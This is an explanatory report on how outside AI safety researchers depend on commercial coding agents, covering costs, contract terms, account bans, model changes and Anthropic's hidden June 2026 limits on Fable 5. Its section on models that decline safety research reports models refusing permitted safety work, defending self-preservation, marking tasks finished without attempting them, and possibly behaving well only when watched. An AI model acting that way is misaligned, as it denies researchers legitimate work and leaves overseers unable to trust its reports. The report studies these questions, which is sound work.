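GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen all come from Chinese companies, and some American politicians want to limit their use. Semafor reported that Senator Tom Cotton called in July 2026 for a ban on Chinese models at government agencies and their contractors, arguing that the models may contain backdoors that an audit would miss. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that proposes keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. It also proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list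 that would tell buyers which models a product contains.

Even if adopted, these recommendations would leave most outside safety researchers free to use Kimi, because researchers such as fellows on private grants do no federal contract work. A university laboratory or nonprofit that tests models under a government contract might have to stop using it, at least for that project, and some universities may find it simpler to apply the same rule to everyone.

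The bill of materials would clear up confusion about where a tool's model comes from. IANS reported that Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and that this became public only when an independent developer identified it. A researcher who left Claude Code for Cursor's own model might have thought they were choosing an American alternative.

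China could also cut off the supply. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Researchers would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind every month.

American developers do release open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 in April 2026. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, compared with 152 for the Kimi model of April 2026 and 158 for GPT-5.5. Nvidia, the chip company, made a more ambitious attempt with Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, welcomed it in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* as part of a possible rallying point for American open models. He had just said that he could not trust Fable 5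 for his own work. Five months after Nemotron's release, the House chairmen still concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. The chairmen have an interest in making the need look urgent, but the companies they investigated had their own money at stake when they chose Chinese models.

### Why a shallow dependence can still be a shared one

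The case that outside researchers are only shallowly dependent is strong for a single group using a single vendor. The group can move to a rival in days and lose perhaps a tenth of its output. Even if it lost access to every closed model, it could rent Kimi, an open-weight model, for less than it was paying before and do most of what it did last spring. Competition also gives vendors a reason to treat customers decently, since Anthropic loses a subscription when a researcher switches to OpenAI.

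But the other groups have the same fallback, since so many of them use Claude Code or Codex. OpenAI could easily take on one customer whose Anthropic account was closed. If Anthropic withdrew a model from everyone, however, the whole field would turn to OpenAI and Google in the same week, along with far more commercial programmers.

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A safety researcher who needed a substitute that week could not have subscribed, however good the model was.

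The suppliers may also restrict access together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies with similar worries about hacking and biological weapons, and one government order could reach all three. Switching to a rival's agent would not help then, and researchers would have to use open-weight models instead. The loss from that switch would be closer to a quarter than a tenth if the lag of open-weight models is at the long end of its estimated range.

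Those models may also depend partly on the American labs. The House chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to developers who trained on answers collected from American models through fraudulent accounts. Lambert finds Anthropic's evidence for such claims too limited to be fully believable. But if the chairmen are right, stricter controls on the closed models would also slow the development of their replacements, and researchers who had to switch would lose more than the lag measured today suggests.

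## What the tools cost and who pays

A researcher can also lose access to a tool because it costs too much. A fellowship, a university or the AI company itself pays for many outside safety researchers' tools. The amounts they provide range from $250 for a summer to $100,000 for a year, and few are for coding agents alone.

### The MATS compute budget

In early 2026, MATS budgeted about $1,000 a week for each fellow's rented processors and model use. It offered the same rate, $12,000 for 12 weeks, when it opened applications for summer 2026. The fellow who described working with Claude Code later reported that the summer cohort would get $2,000 a week instead, to encourage more ambitious projects. The summer total therefore seems to have doubled to $24,000.

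For autumn 2026, MATS gave the budget as $8,000 a month, which is still $2,000 a week because MATS counts four weeks as a month. It converts the current stipend the same way, from $1,600 a week in its *Frequently asked questions* to $6,400 a month in the call for winter 2027. The budget next increases in winter 2027, when MATS will pay up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others.

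| Cohort | Compute per week | Compute in total |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Summer 2026, as announced | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Summer 2026, after the increase | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Autumn 2026 (10 weeks) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | up to $2,000 | up to $24,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | up to $4,000 | up to $48,000 |

On its application page, which announces the summer 2027 round, MATS lists $24,000 of compute and gives no higher figure for technical tracks.

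Fellows do spend this money. The fellow from early 2026 and a teammate asked for $3,000 on top of their budgets. A few others, who trained models by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outputs), spent more than $40,000 each in three months. The early-2026 fellow had assumed they could pay for their experiments from an ordinary salary, but later came to think that serious work needs funding.

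None of these figures is a budget for AI assistants. MATS's *Compute Administrator (Berkeley)*, a job advertisement from May 2026, describes a role that involves managing accounts on processor, API and cloud platforms, helping fellows use MATS's own cluster and tracking each fellow's spending. MATS must therefore know how the money is split between processors and models, but it publishes only the total.

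MATS paid for the fellow's $200-a-month Claude Code subscription, which was 5% of a $4,000 monthly budget and would be just over 1% of the new technical maximum. Nearly all the rest went on processors and on requests to the models in the experiments. The agent probably raises that spending indirectly, since someone who can set up an experiment in an hour will run more of them. The fellow began by leaving two processors running overnight, then switched to renting 32 for half an hour, which uses the same number of processor-hours but leaves the rest of the day free for another experiment.

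### Fellowships, credits and grants elsewhere

The Anthropic Fellows Program budgets about $15,000 a month for computing and other research expenses, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). That is roughly $3,500 a week, a little under the MATS technical maximum, or about $60,000 over the program's four months. Anthropic pays the fellows' stipends and its employees mentor them, so they are outside researchers only in a loose sense. In past cohorts, between a quarter and half of the fellows later received full-time offers from the company.

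Researchers without a fellowship can apply for much less support. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, for work on alignment, misuse and other topics. Applicants accept OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI asks them to read its policy on sharing and publication. OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive. Someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months, which is longer than a MATS fellowship.

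A credit of $1,000 is enough for a modest experiment. It would pay for running the sycophancy test described earlier about 95 times on OpenAI's strongest public model. It would not last long with an agent working alone, since Kirgis and colleagues' Codex agent used three times as much in just over two days.

Universities have started making grants of their own. The Data Sciences Institute's *Claude API Credit Award* offered researchers at the University of Toronto and partner institutions up to $100,000 in Claude tokens, to spend within a year. Projects using the credits for Claude Code could get up to $10,000. Applicants had to request amounts in Canadian dollars, so these limits may be worth noticeably less in US dollars. Only principal investigators who had won or applied for outside grants were eligible, and the competition closed on 25 September 2026. Applicants had to describe their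 AI safety practices, but the award was not aimed at safety research, and the institute's example of a suitable project came from the life sciences.

The University of Michigan's *Claude Code Grant Program* gave faculty and staff $250 each for use between 1 June and 15 August 2026. All the money has been committed, and the university expects to offer more when funds allow. Students could not apply because Michigan had not approved Claude Code for student use. This excluded doctoral students, who, according to the surveys of academics, use coding agents most.

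### What the money buys

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the calculation comes out the same for either company's newest model. If a researcher spent each sum on output alone, it would buy:

| Source of money | Sum | Output tokens at $50 per million | Output tokens at $40 per million |
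|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan grant | $250 | 5 million | 6.25 million |
| OpenAI researcher credits | $1,000 | 20 million | 25 million |
| Toronto award, Claude Code projects | $10,000 | 200 million | 250 million |
| MATS, 12 weeks, early 2026 | $12,000 | 240 million | 300 million |
| MATS, 12 weeks, non-technical, 2027 | $24,000 | 480 million | 600 million |
| MATS, 12 weeks, technical, 2027 | $48,000 | 960 million | 1.2 billion |
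| Anthropic Fellows, four months | $60,000 | 1.2 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Toronto award, research projects | $100,000 | 2 billion | 2.5 billion |

Even the Michigan grant would buy nearly five million words at today's price. But the table overstates how far each sum would go, because a coding agent reads far more than it writes. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, including every file the agent has opened and every error message. In a long session, the model can read the same text a hundred times.

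To make this affordable, the companies store text that the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again, a practice called caching. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for repeat reads on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's basic prices but cut the charge for repeat reads by 75%. If that charge then fell by a fifth with Fable 5.2, as the basic prices did, it would have been about $1 per million tokens on Fable 5.

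Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to write and debug an experiment. It produces 80,000 tokens, and the conversation grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, so the model rereads about 100,000 tokens at each step, or ten million in all. Leaving out the small surcharge for storing text, the session costs:

| | Tokens | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $2.00 | $1.60 |
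| Output | 80,000 | $4.00 | $3.20 |
| Repeat reads | 10 million | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | | $16.00 | $6.80 |

The session now costs less than half what it did six months ago, although advertised token prices fell by only a fifth. Without caching, the session would still cost over $80. The Michigan grant now covers about 37 such sessions, perhaps two or three weeks of steady work, compared with 15 at the June price.

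### Why a flat subscription is worth more than its price

At $6.80 a session, a $200 monthly subscription pays for itself after 30 sessions, or about one and a half per working day. Further sessions cost nothing extra until the user reaches a usage limit. Heavy users go well beyond 30 sessions, and the seven people at METR averaged about 760 transcripts each in a month. Many were probably much shorter than the session above, but even at a quarter of its cost, 760 would come to about $1,300 at API prices.

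Ball wrote in *Joy and Curiosity 69* that $200 a month was not the real price of the tokens people were getting, and that the plans were heavily subsidised. He works on Amp, a competing coding agent that has to buy its models from others, so he has reason to resent the subsidy. He may also be overstating it, because the API price includes the supplier's profit, and subscribers who barely use their plans help pay for those who use them all day. Only the suppliers know whether they lose money on a heavy user.

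A flat price also changes how people work. Paying by the token gives researchers a small reason to skip a second check or another run with a different random seed, and a subscription removes that reason until they are close to the limit. This matters in safety research because so much of an agent's output needs checking. The MATS fellow told newcomers to get the $200 plan because there was no point in hitting the limits of a cheaper one.

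Vendors began to restrict this arrangement in 2026. Agents were using far more tokens than expected, according to LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026), and vendors responded by raising prices and tightening limits. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run other companies' agent software on their Claude plans and directed them to the API. It also briefly tested removing Claude Code from the Pro plan for a small share of new customers, but dropped the idea after complaints.

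SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces ‘programmatic credit pool’ as agentic tool use rises* (2026) describes the compromise that Anthropic announced in May. From 15 June, each paid plan would include a separate monthly allowance for such software, from $20 on the cheapest plan to $200 on the most expensive. The ordinary subscription would still cover chatting with Claude. Users who ran out of allowance could pay for more or wait for the next month, and unused allowance would not carry over.

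A researcher who types instructions into Claude Code would notice little difference. The change matters more to someone who runs Claude inside their own harness, as safety researchers often do to see how an agent behaves in a particular setting. One user quoted by SiliconANGLE called the new allowance "a downgrade dressed up as a feature". If the allowance is charged at today's API prices, $200 buys 29 of the sessions above. Research also comes in bursts, so a group might use almost nothing in a month of reading, then exhaust its allowance within a few days as a conference deadline approaches.

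Pricing for the newest models also moved towards metering. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the Fable 5 launch, said that subscribers might need usage credits for the model after 23 June. GitHub planned to move Copilot to credits the same month, and OpenAI now bills some organisations for ChatGPT by the token. A university billed this way would pay more for every researcher who started using an agent heavily.

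### Will the best tools price researchers out?

Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, argued in his newsletter in November 2025 that the best AI coding tools would price people out. A flat $200 plan had given a student much the same tool as an engineer at a rich company, but he expected that equality to end.

The worry holds even if token prices don't rise, because better agents can put more tokens to useful work. In 2025 an agent might have worked for ten minutes before it needed help, so nobody could spend much on it. If Fable 5.2 now directs a thousand agents and each runs one session like the one above, the job costs $6,800. A software company may be willing to pay that to finish a product sooner, but a doctoral student would have to settle for one agent.

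Some people already spend on this scale. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike recommends reducing such bills mainly by sending easier tasks to cheaper models and giving the agent less to read, but thinks the most expensive tokens are often worth the money for coding. A bill of $10,000 a week is two and a half times the most that MATS will give a technical fellow for everything, including processors.

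Researchers can also pay for speed. OpenAI offers an "Ultrafast" service that runs the same GPT-6.2 Astra model faster. From March 2027, it will cost six times the standard rate, or $240 per million output tokens. A researcher who spends the afternoon waiting for an agent and then correcting it could use the service to fit several more attempts into a day.

Tokens may also become more expensive. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised in his newsletter an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power could cost ten times as much, or more, for some years. Patel argues that as AI systems become able to do more valuable work, the people who want that work done will outbid everyone else for processors, and he expects this to last until robots can build the supply chain cheaply. His example of a use that would be priced out is making trivial short videos, but a safety researcher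 on a small grant could be priced out too. If customers paid the full tenfold increase, the $6.80 session would cost $68.

Since November 2025, though, prices have mostly fallen. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that came before it, and its successors have become cheaper still. OpenAI has cut its top price by a fifth since September. It also reduced the prices of two smaller models in July, and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says that subscribers get more use from their allowances as a result. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI argues that customers should consider the cost per finished task rather than per token, because the model needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. OpenAI is making this argument to sell the model, but cost per task is the right measure. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside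 GPT-6.2 Astra, costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, and OpenAI charges half the Sol rate for work that can wait.

A researcher with $200 a month can therefore almost certainly do more today than when Paleka wrote. But the amount a researcher could usefully spend has grown much faster than prices have fallen. MATS quadrupled its maximum weekly budget for technical fellows between early 2026 and early 2027, while the price of a top model's tokens fell. Part of that increase is for processors, so it doesn't measure the cost of coding agents, but it suggests that falling prices won't make research cheap, because researchers respond by attempting larger projects.

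### How far philanthropy and public money can go

Safety research has donors who could pay the higher bills. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports MATS, which has been able to raise its budgets quickly. MATS also arranges funding for computing when it extends a fellowship.

The case for paying for a coding agent is very strong. When MATS was planning its 2026 cohorts, it estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. If that included the $12,000 compute budget of the time, the other costs came to $2,400 a week. An agent that makes a fellow's work 1.4 times as valuable would then add $960 of value a week, and one that doubles it would add $2,400. The subscription costs about $50 a week, so its price could rise roughly twentyfold, and perhaps nearly fiftyfold, before funding another fellow became a better use of the money.

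The figures of 1.4 and 2 come from METR's survey and are probably too high. But even if the agent made the work only a tenth more valuable, it would be worth $240 a week, almost five times what it costs.

Paying for the agent for the whole field would also be easy. If there are about 510 technical safety researchers outside the labs, as the 2025 headcount implies, a $200-a-month plan for each of them would cost $1.2 million a year, while the MATS technical budget of $4,000 a week for each would cost about $106 million. Whether donors can keep researchers from being priced out therefore depends on what researchers need. One large grant could buy everyone a good agent, but running hundreds of agents around the clock for each person would take a large and permanent share of the field's money. A technical fellow's maximum computing budget is already higher than the full cost of a fellow a year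 earlier, so a funder who pays it gives up the chance to train somebody else.

Donors' money is also unevenly spread. A MATS fellow may have $4,000 a week, while a doctoral student with the same project and no fellowship may have a $1,000 credit for the year. That student is the most likely to be priced out, and would be even if the field had plenty of money.

Public funding could fill some of this gap, but it mostly pays for processors. The US government launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in 2024 to give researchers access to computing, data and other tools they could not afford. MIT ORCD's *Above the Fold* reports that the Massachusetts AI Hub is installing 248 Nvidia B200 processors for shared use. MIT expects to have about a hundred more on its own system, with free basic access. A student could use these to train a small model or run an open-weight one, but would still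 need other funding for Claude or Codex.

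## The terms of supply and what they do to independence

Anyone who pays for an AI assistant accepts its supplier's terms, and a single piece of work can fall under two contracts. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* lists Claude Code on the Pro and Max plans under the consumer terms, while separate commercial terms cover the API. The student in the sycophancy example would write the script in Claude Code under the consumer terms, then send the 1,200 questions through the API under the commercial terms.

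### The ban on competing models

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit using Claude to build anything that competes with Anthropic's own services, and they extend this ban to creating or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Anthropic used almost the same wording in February 2024, and in June 2026 it added technical safeguards to enforce part of the ban.

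The clause may forbid training a model only if the result would compete with Claude, or it may treat every trained model as a competitor. On the broad reading, a student who asked Claude Code to fit a simple statistical classifier to 200 data points would be in breach. Anthropic can hardly intend that, since it recommends its newest public model for running research experiments, but researchers can't be certain from the wording.

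The API contract, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, is clearer. It bans using the services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", so training a model that doesn't compete falls outside the ban.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. The May 2025 version of its services agreement, which covers API and business customers, has a similar rule but allows them to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute those models or sell access to them.

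Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit developing models that compete with its services. The general terms that Google (2026) introduced in July are stricter and forbid using its AI-generated content to develop any machine learning model. Where the two conflict, the service-specific terms take precedence, so the milder rule applies to API customers.

### Trying the clause on ordinary safety work

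Suppose a research fellow wants to know how sycophancy develops during training. They ask a coding agent to write a script that fine-tunes a small open-weight model on flattering answers from a public dataset, then test the result. The fine-tuned model is worse than the original, and nobody would pay for it. This is ordinary safety research, but it uses a commercial assistant to train a model.

On a plain reading, the contracts treat this and three other common jobs as follows:

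| Job | Claude subscription | Claude API | OpenAI API | Gemini API | Google's general terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a test for an existing model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Fine-tune a small model to misbehave | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Train a lie detector on the assistant's answers | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed if kept private | Allowed | Barred |
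| Train and release a better general assistant | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The lie detector shows how a contract can conflict with good scientific practice. Safety researchers often publish classifiers like this one so that others can check them. Once they do, OpenAI's exception no longer covers them, and they have to argue that the classifier doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells. They would probably be right, but a cautious university lawyer might tell them to keep the classifier private.

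Researchers can avoid most of the doubt about Claude's terms by using the API. But heavy users of Claude Code get far more for their money from a subscription, whose terms contain the vaguest clause.

### Account suspension and the 2024 safe harbour proposal

The rules against attacking a model probably matter more to safety researchers than the competition clause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from bypassing their protective measures, and techniques such as Perez's many-shot jailbreaking work by doing exactly that. Google specifically bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

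Anthropic also bans conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to harm of any type, "including reputational harms". A paper showing that Claude deceives its users could well damage Anthropic's reputation. There is no well-known case of Anthropic using this clause against a safety researcher, but the wording is broad enough to allow it.

The companies' powers to suspend an account vary a good deal. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend a consumer's access "at any time without notice" and accepts no liability for doing so, though it offers an appeal. OpenAI must determine that the user broke its rules, that the law requires the suspension or that the use could cause harm, and it also accepts appeals. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also require it to act "reasonably and objectively" in making that decision, and they let users bring disputes in their local courts. A researcher in London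 therefore has firmer rights than one in Berkeley with the same ChatGPT subscription.

OpenAI gives business and API customers more protection. It promises to make reasonable efforts to warn them and to restore access once they have fixed the problem. Google usually gives users its reasons and a chance to respond before it acts.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed stronger protection for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults). Under their legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and disclosed their findings responsibly. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts, and outside bodies such as universities could help decide who qualified. Hundreds of researchers signed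 an open letter supporting the proposal.

Researchers had some reason to worry about bans. A few months earlier, the image company Midjourney had banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its system could reproduce near copies of film stills. Longpre and colleagues argued that the fear of losing an account discouraged research even when no ban followed.

The companies have since adopted parts of the idea. All three have an appeals process, and Google permits attacks on its models within its own testing programmes, though it decides who may join. OpenAI's researcher credits don't exempt anyone from its usage policies. Neither OpenAI's services agreement nor any of the three companies' consumer terms includes a general promise not to act against good-faith safety researchers. In most cases, a researcher still needs the supplier's permission to attack a model without risking such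 action, which the proposal was meant to change.

### What suppliers keep and whom they exclude

Suppliers also receive everything a researcher types into their assistants. Anthropic may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Even if they do, it may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including for its own safety research.

This exception matters because safety researchers write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and safeguards are likely to flag them. If private test questions end up in training data, a later model may do well on the test because it has already seen them. Anthropic's staff could also learn about a weakness before the researcher publishes it.

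OpenAI doesn't train on API customers' data unless they agree. It deletes their content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless it has a legal duty to keep the content or the content broke its rules. A collection of successful jailbreaks would fall under the second exception.

For paid use of the Gemini API, Google logs prompts and answers for a limited period to detect misuse and meet legal requirements. For free use, human reviewers may also read them, and Google may use them to improve its products. Google applies the paid rules to free users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. An American student who runs a test set through the free version may therefore be giving Google material it can use to improve its models.

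These rules can also change with a new model, since Anthropic may require users to accept additional terms for particular services.

All three companies limit their products to certain countries. OpenAI may suspend a customer for using its services outside supported countries, so a fellow who flew home to an unsupported country halfway through a project might have to stop work until they returned. OpenAI also excludes anyone on US restricted-party lists, which include several Chinese universities.

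In September 2025, Anthropic announced a rule excluding organisations more than half owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organisations themselves operate. Few universities or safety nonprofits in America or Europe have such owners. Anthropic's country restrictions have a much larger effect, because they prevent safety researchers in China from using Claude as a tool and from studying it directly. Those researchers can still use the strongest open-weight models, but they can't easily check findings about Claude.

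### When the supplier is also the subject

A company can influence research on its own models without altering anyone's results, by giving free tokens or early access to projects it likes and charging the others full price. Longpre and colleagues similarly criticised the companies' access programmes as too dependent on corporate incentives to replace independent access.

The contracts could also discourage openness about such support. OpenAI forbids its business and API customers from making any public statement about their relationship with the company without written permission. Taken literally, this covers the line in a paper that thanks OpenAI for credits. OpenAI is unlikely to object to being thanked, but a researcher shouldn't need a supplier's consent to declare a conflict of interest.

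The ordinary API is the best protection against favouritism, because a paying customer doesn't have to explain the project. OpenAI's customers also own the output they receive. Support from a company hasn't stopped researchers from publishing unwelcome findings. Greenblatt published his complaint about Claude although Redwood Research advises Anthropic, and the free tokens METR receives didn't keep its staff from investigating the Hugging Face hack.

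Unequal access can still make a comparison misleading. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. One measure was how often a model mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
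|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Early Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned this suspicion, but it may have had it without the team knowing, because they couldn't see its reasoning and it wrote less text while using tools. The company that shared less looked better. Souly and colleagues explain the difference in access, so a careful reader won't be misled, but someone who copies the numbers into a chart might be.

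It is hard to tell whether suppliers steer researchers towards convenient topics, because projects that were never started leave no papers to examine. Comparing the applications suppliers accepted with those they rejected would help. Favouritism is a plausible risk, but no one has shown that it has distorted a published safety result.

### Models that change or disappear

Researchers can't keep a copy of a closed model. Anthropic may change or stop offering its consumer services, and it may update its software without advance notice. OpenAI tells European customers that it does not promise to offer its services forever or in their current form. If a company retires a model, outside researchers can't repeat experiments on it.

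A model can also change while keeping its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Readers of a paper that reported only "GPT-4" would not have known which accuracy to expect.

During one AISI project, Souly and colleagues lost access to an early version of Opus 4.5 and had to use the released version for one comparison. The two had behaved very similarly on related measures, so the switch probably made little difference. But the early version was never public, so other researchers can't repeat the rest of the tests on it.

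The problem is much smaller when the model is only a tool, because another researcher can still run the script it wrote and check it line by line. When the model is the object of study, researchers can name the exact version and publish every reply. The 1,200 replies in the sycophancy test would be about a megabyte. Other people could then check how the student counted the answers, though they couldn't ask the model anything new. Researchers who repeat the experiment on an open-weight model can rerun it for as long as they keep the file.

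This threat has the best evidence behind it, because hosted models do change and some experiments can't be repeated. A result about a retired model can still be accurate, but it may mislead someone who assumes it holds for the current one.

### Models that decline safety research

A model may also refuse to help. AISI found this while testing whether a model would secretly sabotage safety research. It set the tests in an imaginary frontier lab because the major labs already use AI for research and AISI expects them to use it more.

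Souly and colleagues built their tests on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model examines another. The examiner, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the results of the target's commands. The target's instructions described it as a version of Claude Code working inside Anthropic. If the target refused or suspected a test, the examiner could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

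To make the setting realistic, the AISI team inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and reconstructed its tools from them. AISI was working with Anthropic, but an ordinary subscriber who did the same might have breached the ban on reverse engineering.

The scenarios varied in four ways:

- **Goal.** Some projects aimed to make a model less inclined to protect itself or less quick to report supposed wrongdoing. Others had ordinary goals, such as better mathematics.
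- **Task.** The target might have to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitoring system.
- **Model being changed.** This was either the target itself or another model.
- **Supervision.** The target either worked with a user or completed the task alone.

The team found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations, but people who read a sample of the flagged ones judged every conversation in the sample to be a false alarm.

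Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do safety research. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and the team saw no similar pattern in GPT-5. Refusals depended most on the goal of the research, and whether the target was the model being changed made no overall difference. The two models often objected that self-preservation was sometimes legitimate, or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. They also said that an AI should not help train itself without proper human approval, which a safety researcher could reasonably want from a model.

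When working alone, both models often marked a task as finished without attempting it. Sometimes they did the work after two or three automatic reminders.

These tests probably exaggerate how often a researcher would be refused. The team chose goals that had provoked unusual reactions from earlier versions, and it told the examiner to look for misalignment. The examiner sometimes made a harmless task look dubious, such as by turning a project on mathematical ability into one that taught a model to do students' homework. Without that pressure, Sonnet 4.5 refused ordinary research less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused it slightly more often.

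AISI's staff also ran into two refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format some text because it described the test scenarios, saying it did not want to assist with research involving deception. In the other case, a researcher wanted Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher wrote a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. Souly and colleagues describe such incidents as rare. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may refuse more or less often.

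An open refusal delays the researcher but doesn't introduce false numbers into a paper. The researcher can try another company's model or do the work by hand. If every leading model refused to help with the same topic, fewer people might study it, but in AISI's tests one supplier's newest models refused often while a rival's did not.

Hidden sabotage would be far more serious, and the tests can't rule it out. When the team reran ordinary coding tasks in its simulation, the best model could distinguish the results from real Claude Code sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as simulated. A model that behaved badly only when it was highly confident that it was unobserved could have passed.

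For now, careless work like the MATS fellow's "blind" reviews is the more immediate danger to published results. Nothing in the faults Greenblatt described at Redwood Research suggested that Claude was resisting safety research in particular. Neither he nor the fellow pointed to a published safety result that was wrong because of an agent, though neither could have reported an error that everyone missed.

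## What happened when access was limited in June 2026

Outside researchers lost access to Claude Fable 5, a leading model, twice in June 2026, first partly and then completely. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June, it secretly weakened the model's help with some kinds of AI research. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone for almost three weeks. These events are the closest there has been to a real test of how far researchers depend on commercial AI assistants, though both times researchers could still use the models they had been using the week before.

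### The limit in the system card

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to selected partners. To sell the model to everyone, Anthropic added safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers in restricted areas. In its launch post, Anthropic listed these areas as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If a classifier blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would see a notice. Anthropic expected this handover, called fallback, in fewer than 5% of sessions.

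The launch post didn't mention a fourth restricted area, "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Anthropic described that limit only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards. The card's examples were building pretraining pipelines (the systems for the first and largest stage of training) or the infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips.

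Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original passage. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would get no notice. Anthropic named three methods. It could change the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction as it writes. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of parameters.

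Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few customers would be affected much more heavily than the average. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, Anthropic would have weakened its responses to about 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3%. A safety group that trained models could have been one of the affected organisations without knowing it.

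According to the blogger Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the passage ended with an assurance that Claude would still respond helpfully and that the changes should do little except limit Claude's usefulness for developing frontier models. Anthropic didn't say that the model would deliberately insert errors.

Anthropic said it limited access because Fable 5 might help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit also works on companies that are willing to break a contract.

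Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's outside testing supported this. This means Anthropic restricted other people's use of the model for AI research before it thought the model could do such research by itself. The precaution is defensible, since a model can speed up a rival's engineers long before it can replace them. But a company protecting its lead would do the same, and the two motives are hard to separate from outside.

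### The criticism and the reversal

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came both from open-source researchers already critical of Anthropic and from safety experts who usually sided with it. Nathan Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and said it made Anthropic look opposed to science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought it would greatly strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

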